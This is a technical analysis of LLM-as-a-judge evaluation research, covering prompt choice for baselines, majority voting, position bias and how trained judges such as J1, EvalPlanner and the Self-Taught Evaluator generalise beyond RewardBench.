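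| Judge | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Human preference, Arena-Hard prompt | Human preference, AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 59 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 56 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63 | 59 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 67.7 | 67.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer to competition mathematics problems 86% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 63% of the time with the AlpacaEval prompt. Researchers could therefore make Claude look like a strong or a mediocre judge of mathematics just by choosing between these two established prompts.

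GPT-4o's correctness score of 57.6 probably comes from the weaker AlpacaEval prompt. Liu and colleagues report it among results they took from elsewhere. Their human preference scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all match Frick and colleagues' scores for the AlpacaEval prompt, as do their correctness scores for Claude and Llama.

If the Arena-Hard prompt raised GPT-4o's correctness score by 4 to 9 points, as it did for the other three judges, that score would be between 62 and 67. GPT-4o's PPE average would then be between 65 and 67, about level with the seed, and J1's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 7.3 points to between 2.5 and 5.

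J1's 7.2-point gain over its seed on correctness is better evidence that the training worked, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's prompt. But the seed's score can also depend on its prompt. The seed's predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, gained about four points from a change of prompt alone.

The best prompt varies by model. The Arena-Hard prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by 0.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 3.7, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.0. Giving every judge the same prompt can therefore favor one of them.

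### Running a fair baseline

In a fair comparison, GPT-4 is set up as carefully as the trained judge. *S2J* (2025), a paper on the gap between models' ability to solve problems and to judge solutions, partly does this by giving two of its baseline judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, separate prompts chosen to get their best performance.

For a claim about GPT-4, the procedure could be as follows:

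1. Name the exact dated version, and run it on the same pairs, in the same orders and with the same scoring program as the trained judge.
2. Try at least three prompts: the standard one, one that asks GPT-4 to write its own answer first, and one that includes a few solved examples from the trained judge's synthetic data.
3. Choose the prompt on pairs from outside the benchmark. Saha and colleagues already had 300 held-out synthetic pairs for choosing EvalPlanner's checkpoint, and the same pairs could choose GPT-4's prompt.
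4. Run the seed model with the same set of prompts, so that the gain from training does not include a gain from better prompting.
5. Publish all the scores, including those for the prompts that lost, and count the verdicts that the program could not read.

Step 3 matters because picking the best of several prompts on the benchmark itself would inflate GPT-4's score. In a comparison with J1, though, picking GPT-4's prompt this way would be fair, since Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1's checkpoint by its RewardBench accuracy.

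The solved examples in step 2 would show how much of the trained judge's advantage comes from knowing what kinds of fault to expect. If four or five examples of answers to a rewritten prompt raised GPT-4's Chat Hard score to the trained judge's 84.2, the training would mainly have taught a convention that a longer prompt could also convey. The trained judge might still be the better choice, because it would be cheaper to run and the developer would control its weights.

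A claim made today also needs a current model as a second baseline, such as one of the three that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2. The same rules apply to that comparison, because a poorly chosen prompt can also understate a new model's performance.

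## Majority voting and the order of the answers

Majority voting raised the Self-Taught Evaluator's RewardBench total by 0.4 points, while the order of the answers can change it by 5.6 points. Voting removes a judge's random mistakes but can't correct a consistent bias, such as favoring the second answer, and it can make a consistent mistake more certain.

### How voting changes accuracy

A judge that samples its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same pair. Let p be the probability that one judgment of a pair is right. If the judgments are independent and k is odd, the probability that most of k judgments are right is

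P(k) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1) / 2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j judgments out of k. With three judgments, a pair with p = 0.95 comes out right 99.3% of the time, and a pair with p = 0.30 only 21.6% of the time. Voting pushes each pair toward the verdict that the judge already tends to give.

Suppose that 80% of the pairs in a benchmark are easy, with p = 0.95, and 20% are hard, with p = 0.30. The formula gives these accuracies, in percent:

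| Judgments per pair | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 21.6 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 16.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 9.9 | 82.0 |
| 31 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 80.2 |
| No limit | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Three votes give the best result, and by nine votes the gain has disappeared. Adding votes beyond three can barely improve results on the easy pairs, but it can still make results on the hard pairs much worse.

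This explanation comes from Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, who found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as they added votes. Their formula for the best number of votes gives 2.96 in this example. The example doesn't meet the conditions printed with the formula, but the direct calculation in the table gives the same answer.

With unlimited votes, accuracy approaches the share of pairs that the judge gets right more than half the time. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves this, and also proves that an even number of votes, with ties broken at random, is only as accurate as the odd number below it, so 32 votes are no better than 31. It also gives a test of whether voting will help, which needs only two judgments of each pair in a labeled set. Three votes are certain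 to be more accurate than one if pairs with exactly one right judgment are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. In the example above, the shares are 16% and 10%, so the test gives no guarantee, although three votes do help.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a real case very like this example. They had six models check whether research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the coding tasks, three votes raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B by 0.6 points, but nine votes lowered it by 3.6. The model was usually right on 80.2% of the items. On the other 19.8%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one judgment to 6.5% with three and zero with nine. Sorting the items by the same nine judgments guaranteed the zero, but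 not the fall in the overall score. The other five models all gained 0.6 to 4.0 points from nine votes on these tasks, and Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes.

More votes also make a verdict more repeatable, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each. Reproducing the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability took 11 votes on average, but that verdict could still be wrong.

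### What 32 judgments added

The gains from voting in the main papers are small:

| Judge | Benchmark | One judgment | 32 judgments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | RewardBench | 88.3 | 88.7 | 0.4 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | MT-Bench | 78.9 | 79.5 | 0.6 |
| J1, 70B | PPE | 69.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| J1, 8B | PPE | 59.8 | 61.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | PPE | 62.2 | 62.8 | 0.6 |
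| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with an extra model | PPE | 62.2 | 65.2 | 3.0 |

The last row combines voting with a second model, which Liu and colleagues trained to recognize correct judgments. This model selects the best 16 of the 32 judgments before the vote. On PPE, it accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. Voting alone helped DeepSeek-GRM more on RewardBench, where it raised the score from 86.0 to 88.5, and adding the second model raised it to 90.4.

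Voting helps most when the judge has to work something out. With voting, the Self-Taught Evaluator gained 1.5 points on RewardBench's Reasoning section and 0.3 on Chat, stayed level on Safety and lost 0.2 on Chat Hard. The small J1 gained 6.6 points on PPE's mathematics pairs but only 0.3 on its human preferences. Calculation errors are often random, so the other samples can outvote them, but a mistaken idea of what makes a good answer is likely to recur in every sample. Since voting slightly lowered the Self-Taught Evaluator's score on Chat Hard, it can't explain the model's 9.9-point lead over GPT-4 in that section.

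Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about which version of their judge scored 88.7 with majority voting. In the text they attribute the score to the third round of training, which would make the gain from voting 1.2 points, but in their table they list it under the fifth. The section scores support the table, because the voting judge's 84.0 on Chat Hard is close to the fifth round's 84.2 and well above the third round's 79.1.

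The single judgment also used a temperature of 0, while the 32 judgments used 0.7, so the gain of 0.4 combines the effect of voting with the effect of random sampling. These effects can work in opposite directions, as they did for DeepSeek-GRM. Its average over Liu and colleagues' benchmarks fell from 69.9 at a temperature of 0 to 67.9 for one judgment at 0.5, then rose to 71.0 for 32 judgments at 0.5. The gain from voting was 3.1 points over one judgment at 0.5 and 1.1 points over the result at 0.

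Results on other tasks vary. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, and that turning sampling off made the models less accurate. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, taking a vote over three runs of the same request changed the accuracy of four models by −0.40 to +0.41 points.

Majority voting can also make a comparison with GPT-4 unequal. On MT-Bench, the Self-Taught Evaluator scores above GPT-4's 79.1 only when its verdict is a majority vote over 32 judgments and GPT-4's is a single judgment. GPT-4 might also gain from voting, but Wang and colleagues don't report a GPT-4 score with voting.

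### How much the order matters

Wang and colleagues tested the final Self-Taught Evaluator on RewardBench with the answers in different orders:

| Order of the answers | RewardBench total |
|---|---|
| Better answer always first | 85.5 |
| Better answer always second | 91.1 |
| Average of the two | 88.3 |
| Five random orders | 88.3 to 88.9 |

The judge favors the second answer, even though the researchers randomized the order in training, balanced the number of A and B verdicts and took position bias into account when choosing the checkpoint. If a developer uses the judge to compare a new chatbot with an old one and always puts the new one's answers second, the new one gets an unfair advantage.

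The paper recommends reporting the average of the two fixed orders, which equals its headline score of 88.3. RewardBench's leaderboard scores, including GPT-4's, come from one random order. If order affects GPT-4 about as much as it affects the Self-Taught Evaluator, another random order might move GPT-4's score by a few tenths of a point. A shift that size wouldn't overturn a lead of 2.4 points, but it is enough to obscure the gain from voting. In two of the five random orders, the Self-Taught Evaluator scored at least 88.7 with a single judgment.

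Order effects differ widely between models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far each judge was from choosing each position 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-4o by 4.5, J1's seed model Llama-3.3-70B by 5.7, and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Taking more votes from such a judge with the answers in the same order would reproduce its bias.

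The same judge can favor the first answer on one dataset and the second on another. GPT-4o mini favored the first answer in 21 of Yagubyan's 29 pairs. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second answer in 91% of the cases where it picked the same position after the answers were swapped. A correction developed on one benchmark may therefore make the bias worse on another, so showing the judge each pair in both orders is safer.

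### Requiring the right verdict in both orders

Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, also gives half credit for a pair on which the verdict flips:

average accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share that flips

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the larger J1 changes its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the two answers are swapped, and that it is right in both orders on only 61.2%. Its scores in the two orders are still almost the same, at 72.9 and 72.3. The better answer comes first in some pairs and second in others, so a preference for one position gains about as many correct verdicts as it loses.

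The Self-Taught Evaluator has a similar gap on HelpSteer2's validation pairs between its average accuracy (71.0) and its position-consistent accuracy (60.6). By the formula, about 21% of its verdicts flip, compared with 18% for its seed model, which scores 65.5 and 56.5. Training raised both accuracies but did not make the judge less sensitive to order. Some of these flips are probably random, since Wang and colleagues ran this test at a temperature of 0.7.

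The paper doesn't report a position-consistent score for RewardBench, but the totals for the two fixed orders show that it must lie between 76.6 (85.5 + 91.1 − 100) and 85.5, the lower total. Comparing it with GPT-4's usual 85.9 would be unfair, because GPT-4's score would also drop under the stricter rule.

A judge that guesses at random gets 50% on ordinary accuracy but only 25% on position-consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer gets zero on position-consistent accuracy. J1's drop from 72.9% to 61.2% is therefore less alarming than it looks. If its verdicts in the two orders were independent, and each had a 72.9% chance of being right on every pair, both would be right only about 53% of the time.

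Counting a judge as right only when it picks the better answer in both orders can change which judge appears better. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scores 67.4 in the first order and 42.3 in the second, while the small J1 trained from it scores 63.1 and 51.4. A test of only the first order would suggest that training had made the judge worse. But the untrained model is right in both orders on 32.3% of the pairs, and J1 on 42.0%.

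### How J1 reduces the effect of order

Whitehouse and colleagues tested three remedies on the small J1: training on both orders of each pair, rewarding only verdicts that are right in both orders, and scoring each answer separately. For each benchmark, the first column gives the percentage of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. The second gives the percentage on which its verdict flips when the order is swapped or, when it scores answers separately, the percentage on which the two answers tie.

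| Small judge | PPE Correctness: right | PPE Correctness: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, comparing two answers | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, one random order in training | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, both orders in training | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Seed, scoring answers separately | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
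| J1, scoring answers separately | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

Training on both orders made little difference on PPE Correctness. The gain on JudgeBench was larger, at 5.4 points, but that is only 19 of its 350 pairs. Adding the consistency reward had a clearer effect, raising position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness by 4.8 points over training on both orders alone, while accuracy in the benchmark's own order fell from 59.2 to 58.4. The main J1 results come from the version trained on both orders without this reward, so the method can produce a more consistent judge than those results show.

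Scoring the answers separately appears to work best by far, but the comparison favors it. A judge that compares answers must be right twice to get credit for a pair, while separate scores need to be in the right order only once. Random scores with no ties would get 50%, and random comparisons 25%. Giving half credit for both flips and ties puts them on the same scale:

| J1 version | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
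|---|---|---|
| 8B, comparing two answers | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 8B, scoring answers separately | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| 70B, comparing two answers | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| 70B, scoring answers separately | 71.9 | 68.3 |

By this measure, separate scoring is no better on PPE Correctness, and on JudgeBench it helps the small model but not the large one. Its main advantage is that it produces an explicit tie where the verdict would otherwise depend on the order of the answers. This may help a developer who can discard tied pairs or send them to a person.

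Separate scoring also gains much more from repeated sampling than comparison does. Averaging 32 samples of the larger model's score for each answer raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0 to 74.8. Before averaging, 13.7% of the pairs were tied, so breaking those ties at random would have added about 6.9 points. The remaining gain of about 2.9 points suggests that the averaged scores were also more accurate. On PPE as a whole, this version reached 70.0, close to the comparing version's 70.4 with 32 votes.

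Unlike a majority vote, averaging preserves how strongly the judge prefers one answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes a way to use this information with only one run, by weighting each possible verdict or score by the probability that the model assigns to it. This method beat taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

### Making the comparison fair

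A fair comparison gives both judges the same number of samples and the same treatment of order, and reports what each one cost. In practice:

1. Run each judge once on every pair in both orders. Report the average accuracy and the position-consistent accuracy.
2. If one judge votes, give the other the same number of votes, with half of them in each order. Include the score for a single sample at the same temperature, so that readers can see what voting added.
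3. Report any extra model that filters or weights the votes as part of the judge, and show the result without it.
4. Give the number of tokens or the price per pair.

Splitting the votes between the two orders takes no extra compute and cancels some of the position bias. DeepSeek-GRM's voting is similar, because Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample.

Voting uses many more tokens for a small gain. Whitehouse and colleagues report that most of their pairwise judges settle at about 500 tokens per judgment, so one judgment in each order takes about 1,000 tokens, while 32 judgments take about 16,000. For the larger J1, using 32 judgments raised the PPE score by 0.8 points.

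A developer with that budget might do better with a stronger model. Liu and colleagues found that 32 votes from their 27-billion-parameter judge did as well on RewardBench as one judgment from a version with 671 billion parameters. The 32 runs may well need more computation, because the large model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

Votes can also come from different models, which can remove mistakes that one model would repeat every time. But errors that the models share limit the benefit. Hossain and colleagues estimate that a panel of ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Among the panels they tested, those that mixed leading commercial models with open ones had the most accurate majority vote.

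## Whether the gains appear on other benchmarks

Outside RewardBench, training improved these judges most where one of the two answers is objectively wrong or breaks an instruction. The 70-billion-parameter judges score almost the same as their seed model at predicting which of two chatbot answers people voted for. J1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, improved most consistently.

### Which scores are held out

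A benchmark is held out if the developers did not use it to train the judge, choose the checkpoint or design the training data. RewardBench does not clearly meet this standard for any of the three judges.

Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's final model by its overall RewardBench accuracy, so its score of 93.3 is the best of several attempts. This selection probably explains little of J1's 7.9-point gain. Suppose they compared ten equally good checkpoints, as many as EvalPlanner's training could save. If the scores varied independently with a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest would be about 0.8 points above the average. Real checkpoints from one run agree on most items, so their scores would vary less.

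Saha and colleagues used 300 synthetic pairs to choose EvalPlanner's checkpoint, but they used RewardBench to compare types of plan and stages of training. Wang and colleagues chose the Self-Taught Evaluator's checkpoints using a "held out set" that they don't describe. They also used RewardBench to compare sources of prompts and ways of producing bad answers, and their main run uses the synthetic options that scored highest. If they made those comparisons before the main run, the RewardBench results influenced their choice of training data.

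Some of the other benchmarks aren't fully independent either. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's validation pairs to choose checkpoints in the runs that mixed synthetic and human-labeled data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that RM-Bench takes its prompts from the same pool as RewardBench. Choosing J1 by its RewardBench score may therefore also have favored a model that does well on RM-Bench.

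Whitehouse and colleagues tested eight versions of the small J1, with different rewards, prompts and training settings, on all their benchmarks. They could therefore have picked the version that did best on them, but the results don't suggest that they did so for JudgeBench, where the main version scores 42.0 and two others score over 44.

EvalPlanner and J1 trained on problems from MATH, which is also a source of pairs in PPE Correctness and RewardBench's Reasoning section. MATH has separate training and test problems, but neither paper states which ones the researchers used. In the worst case, they drew EvalPlanner's 4,141 pairs from all 12,500 problems, and about a third of the test problems would also be in the training data. Even then, the overlap couldn't explain J1's whole gain on PPE's MATH pairs, from 73.1 to 86.0, because getting every pair from that third right would add only about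 9 of the 12.9 points. Without the MATH pairs, J1's gain on PPE Correctness falls from 7.2 points to 5.8.

All three judges trained on prompts from the published WildChat collection. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts also come from WildChat users, but Malik and colleagues took them from unreleased conversations. These prompts should therefore be new to the judges, although they come from the same kind of user.

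### What the benchmarks test

- **MT-Bench** measures agreement with people's votes, here without ties and averaged over both orders.
- **HelpSteer2's validation split** counts the answer with the higher total on the dataset's five human ratings as better.
- **RM-Bench** has about 4,000 items that test whether a judge notices small errors in content and ignores differences in style. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more polished style, and in its Hard comparisons the wrong answer does.
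- **JudgeBench** has 350 difficult pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. A judge must be right in both orders.
- **FollowBenchEval** has 205 pairs of answers to prompts with up to five constraints, such as a word limit, and only one answer in each pair meets them all. Saha and colleagues built it for the EvalPlanner paper, and it also requires the right verdict in both orders.
- **PPE Preference** has about 10,200 votes by Chatbot Arena users.
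- **PPE Correctness** has about 12,700 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions from five established tests.
- **RewardBench 2** has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. A judge must pick the good one, so guessing earns 25%.

### Seed models and trained judges compared

Each cell gives the seed model's score and then the trained judge's. The RewardBench row is there for comparison.

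| Benchmark | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner, 70B | J1, 70B | EvalPlanner, 8B | J1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 → 90.0 | 85.4 → 93.8 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 69.5 → 83.0 | 69.5 → 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 → 73.6 | 69.5 → 82.1 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 54.0 → 68.1 | 54.0 → 73.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 → 46.8 | 52.2 → 65.4 | 52.2 → 69.3 | 30.2 → 45.3 | 30.2 → 48.3 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 → 48.3 | 48.6 → 56.6 | 48.6 → 60.0 | 32.3 → 30.2 | 32.3 → 42.0 |
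| PPE Correctness | – | 65.7 → 70.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 54.7 → 53.0 | 54.7 → 59.2 |
| PPE Preference | – | 65.9 → 65.6 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 56.4 → 55.5 | 56.4 → 60.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5 → 71.0 | – | – | – | – |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 → 78.9 | – | – | – | – |

The Self-Taught Evaluator's HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench scores come from its own paper and are for the original judge, built on Llama-3-70B. Its other scores come from Saha and colleagues, who tested the later version built on Llama-3.1-70B. The judges in the EvalPlanner and J1 columns use Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B as the seed model.

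Sampling error is large on the two smallest benchmarks, where a single score has a standard error of about 2.7 points (JudgeBench) or 3.5 points (FollowBenchEval). Without item-level results, a difference between two judges has to exceed about 7.4 points on JudgeBench, or 9.7 on FollowBenchEval, to be statistically significant. Scores also vary with training details. Across the eight versions of the small J1, they range from 39.4 to 44.9 on JudgeBench and from 41.0 to 50.2 on FollowBenchEval, but only from 84.1 to 85.8 on RewardBench.

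PPE is much larger, so a score on PPE Preference has a standard error of about 0.5 points. On PPE Correctness the usual formula gives 0.4, but that is too low because Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt's set of answers. If a judge always did equally well on all five, the error would be 0.9, so the true figure is between 0.4 and 0.9.

The two papers also describe RM-Bench scoring differently. Saha and colleagues write that a judge had to be right with the two responses shown in both orders, while Whitehouse and colleagues write that they used one random order. Yet both papers list 69.5 for the seed and 82.1 for EvalPlanner, so one of the descriptions must be wrong. If J1's score used a different rule from the other two, its 0.6-point lead over EvalPlanner would not show which judge is better.

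### Gains where one answer is wrong

J1 gets 40 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right than its seed model does, far more than chance would explain. It scores below the reasoning models it was compared with, o1-mini (64.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (68.9), although the gap with o1-mini could be due to chance. GPT-4o's score on these pairs varies so much with the prompt that it is a poor reference point.

On PPE Correctness, J1 improved in all five parts:

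| Part of PPE Correctness | Seed | EvalPlanner, 70B | J1, 70B | J1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 72.1 | 78.4 | 79.0 | +6.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 73.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | +12.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 61.2 | 64.4 | 65.9 | +4.7 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 59.6 | 62.2 | 66.0 | +6.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62.3 | 64.3 | 67.3 | +5.0 |

The gain is largest in mathematics, as the training data would suggest. The gain in code is more impressive because the training prompts came from WildChat's reasoning category and from MATH, not from a set of coding problems. The wrong answers in PPE are also a model's failed attempts at the original prompt, so the judge can't identify them by noticing that they answer a rewritten one.

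The Self-Taught Evaluator did much worse on this kind of test. It scored 2.0 points below its seed model on JudgeBench, a difference of seven pairs, and gained five pairs on FollowBenchEval. Neither change means much by itself, but this version gained 6.0 points on RewardBench and showed no comparable gain on either of these benchmarks. Its JudgeBench coding score fell from 50.0 to 38.1, but that is a loss of only five of the 42 coding pairs.

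The Self-Taught Evaluator improved more on RM-Bench, by 8.7 points, and EvalPlanner improved by 12.6. Compared with its Llama-3.3 seed, EvalPlanner gained 3.6 points on the Easy comparisons, 14.5 on the Normal ones and 19.5 on the Hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. This suggests that the skill that raised its Chat Hard score, preferring a correct answer to a polished one, also works on another benchmark. EvalPlanner may have overcorrected slightly against polish, since it scores 84.3 on the Hard comparisons but 81.1 on the Easy ones, where style should favor the correct answer.

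A judge's RewardBench total reveals little about how it will score on these other tests, as two versions of EvalPlanner show. The version built on Llama-3.1-70B scores 93.9 on RewardBench, and the one built on Llama-3.3-70B scores 93.8. On JudgeBench they score 50.9 and 56.6, and on FollowBenchEval 56.6 and 65.4. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but the Llama-3.3 version scores higher on both tests, and it leads by 2.1 points on RM-Bench. The Llama-3.1 version scores only 0.6 points higher on JudgeBench than its seed model.

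### Little change on human preferences

On Chatbot Arena users' votes, the larger J1 scores only 0.4 points above the model it was trained from and 0.8 below GPT-4o, and chance could explain both differences. EvalPlanner's score fell by 0.3 points. Judging by more than 10,000 votes, training made almost no difference to how well the 70B judges predict which answer a user will choose.

J1 had little room to improve on PPE Preference. The best score that Whitehouse and colleagues list is 68.3, for a scalar reward model from DeepSeek, and R1 scores 68.0. Users disagree too often for any judge to get close to 100%. But some models score about two points higher than J1, so it has not reached the limit.

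The Self-Taught Evaluator's MT-Bench results are similar. Its small gain in agreement with people came entirely in the first round of training, but its RewardBench total rose another 4.4 points over the next four rounds. The model therefore learned something in those later rounds that MT-Bench doesn't measure.

Two results don't fit this pattern. The Self-Taught Evaluator gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2, where people also supplied the labels. HelpSteer2's annotators rated correctness and coherence separately, whereas Arena users vote for whichever answer seems better overall, so HelpSteer2 may be closer to the tests with right and wrong answers. The small J1 gained 3.9 points on PPE Preference. Its seed model scored 56.4, not far above chance, so it probably had more obvious mistakes to correct.

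Results from other models also suggest that RewardBench is a poor guide to human preferences. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own scalar reward models on RewardBench and other benchmarks, and report strong correlations between the scores. But three of the 17 were models that they had trained badly on purpose, and a few very low scores can make any two benchmarks seem to agree. Recalculating the correlations without those three gives a different picture:

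| Correlation with RewardBench | All 17 models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| PPE Preference | 0.94 | 0.26 |

With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.26 can't be distinguished from zero. RewardBench can easily separate a broken reward model from a working one. Among working models that score between 76 and 89 on it, a higher score is a fairly good sign that a model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it is little evidence of agreement with users.

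### Reinforcement learning compared with DPO

EvalPlanner and J1 use the same kind of training pairs and the same seeds, so comparing them gives some idea of what the training method contributes. J1 scores higher on all five test sets outside RewardBench, at both model sizes. Among the 70B judges, J1 leads by 0.6 points on RM-Bench, 3.9 on FollowBenchEval, 3.4 on JudgeBench, 2.7 on PPE Correctness and 0.7 on PPE Preference. Most of these differences are too small to be convincing on their own, but their consistency is notable given that EvalPlanner scores slightly higher on RewardBench.

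The small judges differ more. EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench, but its scores on JudgeBench and both parts of PPE fell slightly below its seed model's. J1 gained on all of them. On JudgeBench, the weakest of the small J1's eight versions scored 39.4, 9.2 points above EvalPlanner. The comparison is less clear on FollowBenchEval, where three of those versions scored below EvalPlanner.

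One plausible explanation is that J1 kept learning from its latest mistakes, while EvalPlanner learned from judgments written in advance. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Whitehouse and colleagues selected J1 using RewardBench rather than synthetic pairs, used a different prompt, and let J1 write up to 4,096 tokens, while Saha and colleagues limited EvalPlanner to 2,048. The small EvalPlanner's scores also come from the J1 paper, where it is a rival method.

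### How much comes from learning to reason

Some of J1's gains might come from learning to reason at length rather than from learning to judge. Whitehouse and colleagues' results include a useful comparison. DeepSeek took the same Llama-3.3-70B model and trained it on 800,000 examples written by R1, without training it specifically as a judge. Its gains over the seed can be set beside J1's:

| Benchmark | Gain from R1's examples | Gain from J1's training |
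|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| RM-Bench | +11.3 | +13.2 |
| FollowBenchEval | +2.4 | +17.1 |
| JudgeBench | −2.6 | +11.4 |
| PPE Correctness | +5.4 | +7.2 |
| PPE Preference | +0.2 | +0.4 |

General training in reasoning produced a gain 86% as large as J1's on RM-Bench and 75% as large on PPE Correctness. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement on both benchmarks from an ordinary reasoning model. This makes J1's gains there weaker evidence for the value of synthetic preference pairs, although J1 may have improved for a different reason.

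J1's gains on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are better evidence, because the distilled model hardly improved there. But both benchmarks require the right verdict in both orders, and J1 was trained on every pair in both orders while the distilled model was not. Some of J1's advantage on these benchmarks may therefore come from being less sensitive to order rather than from finding more errors.

### Whether human labels carry over better

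These uneven results might seem to be the price of training without human labels. But judges trained on labeled preferences have the same problem.

Skywork-Critic and the Llama-3.1 version of EvalPlanner score almost the same on RewardBench, and neither generalizes better overall to the other benchmarks. EvalPlanner is ahead by 5.9 points on RM-Bench and 4.4 on FollowBenchEval, but behind by 6.2 on JudgeBench. Only the RM-Bench difference is clearly larger than chance would explain.

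*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested Skywork-Critic on RewardBench, where it scored highest of all the models compared, and on two other benchmarks. On RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 65.5, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.0 without any training as a judge. On the researchers' own JudgerBenchV2, it scored 52.4, while every model not trained as a judge scored at least 57. JudgerBenchV2 takes the majority verdict of three large models as correct, so a low score there shows disagreement with those models but doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. The researchers say many models have overfit to RewardBench because its data is old and covers a narrow range of situations.

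*S2J* reports that RISE-Judge-7B, trained on 40,000 preference pairs, scores 88.2 on RewardBench, 9.1 points above its seed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On PPE Preference it scores 59.8, which is 0.6 points below the seed. The pattern was similar for the small EvalPlanner. The S2J judge has the same seed as RISE-Judge-7B but trained partly on human preferences from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset, and it gained 3.9 points on PPE Preference. The small J1 gained the same amount without such labels. This comparison is rough, because the seeds differ and the S2J researchers tested at most 512 items from any subset, but it suggests that labeled preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small judge to get better at predicting users' votes.

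### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench and weights six domains equally: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Malik and colleagues' list of top models includes none of the three judges. The best model on that list, a scalar reward model from Skywork, scores 84.1. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o at 64.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 86.7 on the original. A judge would therefore match GPT-4o on RewardBench 2 with a score of about 65, which would be very poor on the original.

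RewardBench 2's new prompts make it a better test of these judges than RewardBench, but scores on its Focus domain need careful interpretation. To build Focus, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt slightly and used answers to the rewritten versions as the bad answers, as LLMBar did. For example, one prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers discuss the bombings' effect on international relations, the environment and public opinion. The WildChat training pairs for all three judges have the same kind of fault, so a high Focus score would show that the judges can spot this fault on new prompts, but not that they can spot other faults.

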